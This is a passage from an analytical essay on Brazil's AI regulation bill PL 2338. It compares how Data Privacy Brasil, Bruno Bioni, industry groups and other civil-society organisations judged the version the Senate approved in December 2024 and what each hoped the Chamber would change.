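On 5 December Gomes thanked business groups for supporting his report: Febraban, the banking federation; CNSaúde, which represents private health providers; and Fiesp, the industry federation of São Paulo. He said the CNI had indicated "convergence" with the text and made recommendations, which is a little weaker than an endorsement. Febraban had said publicly that the bill was an adequate and viable way to deal with a complex subject.

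ABES wanted more changes before any vote and warned senators not to count on the Chamber to fix the text later. The consumer organisation Idec, by contrast, complained that each new version removed more rights while large technology companies became more supportive of the bill.

Businesses were probably divided over the bill because it affects industries differently. Zanatta and Rielli note that companies in many sectors had wanted to avoid a powerful new agency, and the Senate gave them a system built around existing regulators. A bank would answer mainly to the Central Bank, which it already knows. A software company that trains its own models gained less, since it still faced the copyright chapter.

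## What Bioni and his organisation said was gained and lost

Bioni does not appear to have published a verdict on the Senate's vote under his name alone. The fullest one he signed is *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, written with Mendes and Virgilio Almeida, a former federal secretary for information technology policy, and published in the newspaper Folha de São Paulo in July 2025. Bioni and Mendes had both worked on the Commission's draft, from which the bill descended, Mendes as rapporteur. In December 2024, the public positions came from Data Privacy Brasil and from Bioni's fellow directors there, Zanatta and Rielli.

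### The note of 3 December 2024

Data Privacy Brasil's press office issued *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), which no individual signed, on the day the committee had planned to vote. The organisation supported Gomes's draft of 28 November, which it thought sought to balance innovation and fundamental rights. It regretted the cuts to workers' rights in that draft, because Brazil's Constitution promises workers protection against automation.

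Data Privacy Brasil was also alarmed by lobbying from traditional industry and the large platforms. It warned of attempts to dilute the text by deleting the copyright chapter, exempting more of the development process, and taking recommendation systems off the high-risk list.

The copyright chapter survived. Recommendation systems came off the list in the redraft that Gomes released the same day, so the warning had no effect. (The note cites item VIII by mistake, but its description clearly fits item XIII.)

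The result on exemptions is harder to judge. Gomes had already exempted research, testing and development before market release in the draft that the organisation was endorsing, and in December he refused to widen the exemption. Data Privacy Brasil may have disliked the existing exemption or feared a wider one. The second seems more likely, because a few days later Zanatta and Rielli described the exemption without complaint and noted that consumer, environmental and data protection law would still apply to exempt projects.

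On 3 December, Data Privacy Brasil therefore supported a draft that still listed recommendation systems as high-risk. That support gives little indication of what the organisation thought of the text the Senate approved a week later.

### What Zanatta and Rielli counted as kept and lost

Zanatta and Rielli assessed the later text in an analysis published after the committee's vote on 5 December and before the full Senate's on 10 December. They welcomed the committee's agreement "very positively". They thought the core of the Commission's draft had survived, above all the grading of duties by risk. They called it crucial that regulators could still add uses to the high-risk list, since there had been pressure to weaken that power, possibly with the federal government's support. They counted the copyright rules among the main victories for civil society and creators.

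The list of bans had also grown. Mendes had named three main ones in 2022, and the committee's text added autonomous weapons and systems that predict crime from people's traits or past behaviour. But the high-risk list includes systems that administrative authorities use to predict offences by profiling individuals, so it is unclear how far the ban on predicting crime goes and which provision would apply to police software.

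Another ban covers systems whose purpose is to induce harmful behaviour. Zanatta and Rielli read it broadly. They wrote that nobody could distribute a chatbot that imitates characters and encourages harmful behaviour, and they mentioned an American fourteen-year-old who died after compulsively using one. But the maker of such a chatbot would say its purpose was companionship or entertainment.

Zanatta and Rielli mention facial recognition only once, in a parenthesis, as a point of disagreement. The 2022 draft had left live facial recognition to a later federal law, but the committee's text sets out the permitted uses. With a judge's authorisation, police could use it in criminal investigations where other evidence is unobtainable. They could also use it to find missing people, recapture fugitives, and catch people in the act of a crime that carries more than two years in prison. Data Privacy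 Brasil had opposed the technology throughout 2024, but Zanatta and Rielli did not count these exceptions as a setback.

They listed three changes as "possible setbacks": the deletion of the information-integrity criterion from article 15, the new article 77 on online content, and the loss of the general duty on developers of generative AI. Separately, they acknowledged that the final version reduced protections for workers. They did not mention that recommendation systems had been removed from the high-risk list, which was probably the platforms' largest gain. They set out the twelve remaining uses without saying that there had been thirteen, although they were comparing the November and December texts and their organisation had warned about this item days before. They may have overlooked the change or thought that article 77 covered it.

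Zanatta was fairly relaxed about information integrity. He told Núcleo, in the report published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, that the concept was new and that specialists did not agree on what it meant. He said the government's insistence on keeping it somewhere in the bill had prolonged the negotiations. Yet he also counted the concept's removal from article 15 as a possible setback.

Zanatta and Rielli urged approval partly because they thought the alternatives were worse. They recalled that in 2021 and 2022 much of the private sector had wanted a law that set out principles but did not regulate risk, which they thought would achieve nothing in the most dangerous cases. They also feared further cuts to the high-risk rules and to the regulators' powers. The committee's text was plainly better than those alternatives, so it made sense to ask senators to pass it. It was still weaker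 on platforms than the draft their organisation had endorsed that same week.

### Bioni's signed verdict of July 2025

Bioni and colleagues wrote in Folha while the Chamber was holding its hearings, and the political setting had changed by then. They began with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had asked the US Congress for extensive, preventive regulation in 2023 and returned two years later with a very different message. They attributed the shift partly to the technology industry's new alignment with the Trump administration.

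They called the Senate's changes to the bill a "metamorphosis". In their view, Gomes's redrafts and the public hearings had produced a genuinely Brazilian model with support from several sectors, so critics could not simply repeat their objections to the EU's AI Act. Europe had adopted a long, prescriptive law that might soon be out of date, with central supervision by a new AI Office. Brazil would rely on its existing agencies, coordinated by the ANPD.

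The duties would also depend on the risk. An AI system that controls irrigation and fertiliser on a farm would need no impact assessment or explanation of its decisions, while one that decides who can receive social assistance would face much stricter requirements. Bioni and his co-authors also praised the planned panel of scientists and the committee with seats for industry, academics and civil society. Bioni had told senators in 2023 that this kind of participation makes a regulator harder to capture.

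They cited a state law in Goiás, which some people were promoting as an alternative to the federal bill, as an example of what to avoid. They objected that it put the rights of developers and operators before those of the people affected. It devoted two chapters to attracting data centres and implied that environmental rules would be simpler, but did not clearly reserve computing capacity for Brazilian companies or universities. They thought enforcement would be open to political interference because a unit under the state government's secretariat would be responsible for it. They compared the approach to Texas's and warned that a national version would leave Brazil exporting data and natural resources while importing systems unsuited to the country.

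The point about enforcement is the strongest of these. A unit that answers to the governor's circle would find it hard to investigate the state's own software, or a company the governor has just persuaded to invest. The example of faulty facial recognition in Goiás is weaker. They cited it as evidence of how imported technology affects local inequality, but did not mention that PL 2338 would also let police use live facial recognition, under conditions.

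### Whether regulation holds back innovation

In the article, Bioni and his co-authors argued more broadly that Brazil need not choose between regulation and innovation. They believed that clear rules give companies legal certainty, and that public support for science should accompany those rules. They cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's books with Simon Johnson and James Robinson for the view that technology brings general prosperity only where rights and institutions are strong. Almeida had already made a similar case with two other co-authors in *AI Regulation Versus AI Innovation* (Filgueiras, Mendonça and Almeida, 2025), which called the choice a "fake dichotomy".

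Bioni's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, made much the same argument in *Regulation Won't Hold Back AI Innovation in Brazil*, an unsigned article about two events in June. It pointed out that the consumer code and the data protection law had not harmed the market economy, and that health care, aviation and finance are both heavily regulated and innovative. It also described asking ChatGPT to play a lobbyist opposed to all AI regulation and give three quick arguments. The chatbot produced familiar ones, including that regulation kills innovation, which shows only that these arguments are common.

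Both articles rely heavily on the example of Pix, Brazil's popular instant-payment system, which grew out of cooperation between the Central Bank and financial institutions. Pix shows that a capable regulator can promote innovation. But the Central Bank created and runs Pix itself, in a sector it already knew well, so the example supports having existing agencies regulate AI more than it supports a general law. It also doesn't show what an impact assessment would cost a small software company.

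Industry has that cost in mind when it calls the text too strict. Rodolfo Fücher, vice-president of the board of the software association ABES, writing in a personal capacity, warned that Brazil was trying to build the most restrictive framework in the world. He thought it technically unfeasible to track all the copyrighted works used in training, and he expected a flood of lawsuits if judges could make companies prove that they had done nothing wrong. He also objected that the bill first imposes a long list of duties on everyone, then leaves sector agencies to decide later which ones to relax.

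His copyright complaint overstates the duty. The bill requires a published summary and protects trade secrets, although even a summary may be difficult to produce for a model trained on trillions of data points. The rule he attacked on lawsuits seems milder than the Commission's 2022 draft. It would let judges shift the burden of proof when the victim is economically weaker or the system makes proof excessively difficult, while the draft would have presumed fault or, for high-risk systems, made it irrelevant.

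His objection to the order of events is the most serious, because it concerns the feature of the bill that Bioni liked most. If sector agencies fill in the details later, a company cannot know today what its duties will be. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026), a São Paulo business paper, similarly warned in May 2026 that a law meant to bring predictability might instead create uncertainty. By then the executive had proposed a complementary bill to create the SIA, so the arrangement Bioni praised most depended on two proposals.

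### Five requests to the Chamber

Bioni and his co-authors did not consider the Senate's text finished. They asked the deputies to improve it in five ways:

- rules on data governance, with "data spaces" through which organisations could share data for training AI;
- a stronger role in the SIA for Cade, Brazil's competition authority, so that it could act against monopolistic practices;
- money for digital literacy and for licensing copyrighted data;
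- support for AI built on open standards and for public-interest projects that fit Brazil's industrial priorities;
- a compulsory periodic review of the national AI plan.

These requests mostly concern development and market power, and none would restore anything the Senate cut in November and December. Bioni and his co-authors did not mention recommendation systems, the deleted duty on generative AI, information integrity or the lost protections for workers.

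The omission may have been tactical. In July 2025 the alternative under discussion was deregulation on the Goiás model, and a list of losses would have weakened their claim that the Senate had found a balanced solution. But the omission also fits Bioni's October 2023 testimony, which was mainly about the law's structure. He may have cared less about this item than his organisation did.

Data Privacy Brasil went into more detail two months later in *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), which lists Bioni, Rielli and Zanatta as directors but is the collective work of the research team. The team worked with the IDP, a law school where both Bioni and Mendes teach, to turn the request for data governance into draft definitions. They also proposed a right to object to companies training AI on one's personal data. X, LinkedIn and Meta had begun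 using such data by default, and the team found the existing right to object ineffective in practice.

Returning to disinformation, the organisation wrote that the bill recognises the importance of reliable information but lacks specific tools against false AI-generated content, such as compulsory labels and audits. In December, Zanatta and Rielli had counted a rule on synthetic content among the provisions that survived. The two positions are compatible because that rule requires an identifier that can be used to verify where a video came from, which need not be a label that a viewer would notice.

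Bioni does not seem to have published a new assessment of the bill in 2026, but he contributed, apparently that year, to an MIT Sloan Management Review expert panel on how companies should govern AI. According to Data Privacy Brasil's summary, he argued that risk governance must cover both good and bad effects on the workforce. He was not writing about PL 2338, but one way to do this would have been to let workers take part in impact assessments, a right the Senate had removed from the bill.

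### "Less prescriptive" by choice or by concession

Bioni and his co-authors presented the bill's lighter approach as a deliberate choice. This is largely right about the regulators. Since at least 2023, Bioni had argued for a mix of common minimum standards and sector rules, both to the Senate and in a study with Marina Garrote and Paula Guedes that Zanatta and Rielli quote. The Senate dropped the centralised authority in mid-2024, which also suited many companies, though for different reasons.

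The later cuts were concessions. When Gomes made the preliminary assessment optional and deleted the duty on generative AI, he removed requirements rather than leaving details to an agency that knew the field better. Bioni recommends the bill's model for its adaptability, but Article 77 makes the law more rigid, since it probably stops regulators from dealing with recommendation systems when new evidence of harm appears.

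The bill is also unlikely to be less prescriptive than the EU's act in every respect. ITS Rio's count of shared duties in the November draft suggests otherwise. According to Laís Martins, the think tank also found duties specific to the public sector that the European law lacks. Gomes cut some duties after that count but kept the basic division of work among the companies involved.

The authors also contrasted European rules that apply in advance ("ex ante") with a Brazilian approach that regulates AI's use afterwards ("ex post"). Taken literally, this is wrong for high-risk systems, because their makers or users must complete an impact assessment before release. The Portuguese wording suggests they meant only that agencies will later write the detailed rules for each context. If so, many of the bill's requirements are still to be set, and nobody can yet say how strict they will be.

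In its proposals to the Chamber, Data Privacy Brasil asked the deputies to remove the sector agencies' power to make rules on the procedure for impact assessments, the area Bioni coordinated in the Commission. Under separate procedures, a hospital's diagnostic tool and a bank's credit model could face quite different standards, and an agency close to its industry might require very little. The request is consistent with Bioni's 2023 call for common minimum standards, but it is a step towards the centralised model that he and his co-authors criticised in Europe.

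### Harsher verdicts from civil society

Others who wanted strong regulation were less satisfied. Jonas Valente, of the Oxford Internet Institute, and Helena Martins, a professor at the Federal University of Ceará, argued in Brasil de Fato that a law with advanced safeguards can still achieve little if those safeguards apply to only a few systems. They did credit Gomes, as Zanatta and Rielli did, with keeping the list of high-risk systems open. They were writing about the draft of 28 November, not the approved text, but their argument became stronger the following week, when Gomes took a whole class of systems off that list.

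They saw a loophole in the simpler rules for public-interest and industrial-policy projects, and Bioni and his co-authors quoted nearly the same words from the bill when they asked the Chamber to support such projects. A project can be funded without being excused from safeguards, but they did not say how they would keep funding separate from exemptions.

The press freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders blamed technology companies and far-right parties for the exclusion of moderation and recommendation systems from the law's scope, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. This slightly overstates the exclusion, because the bill's basic rights to information, data protection and non-discrimination still cover those systems. But the organisation named the change that Bioni and his closest colleagues did not mention. Bia Barbosa, its advocacy coordinator for Latin America, also answered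 the charge of censorship more directly than they did, saying that information integrity was about making systems more reliable and should not force platforms to moderate individual posts.

André Fernandes directs a law and technology institute in Recife and belongs to Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition that also includes Data Privacy Brasil. He saw progress in the bill, but told Brasil de Fato shortly before the committee's vote that its controls were only partly sufficient. He said that much had been moved out of the high-risk category or changed from rules into good practices. He also wanted police to use facial recognition only with a judge's authorisation, but the approved text lets police who catch someone in the act use it without authorisation if they notify a judge immediately.

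According to Brasil de Fato, Fernandes said after the vote that the cuts on information integrity had diluted the text but might have a limited effect. He regarded them as a concession needed to pass the bill, because the rapporteur's own political base was pressing for them. He objected to the concession, while Zanatta and Rielli put more weight on what was gained in return. Gomes named the coalition among the bill's supporters when he presented his final report.
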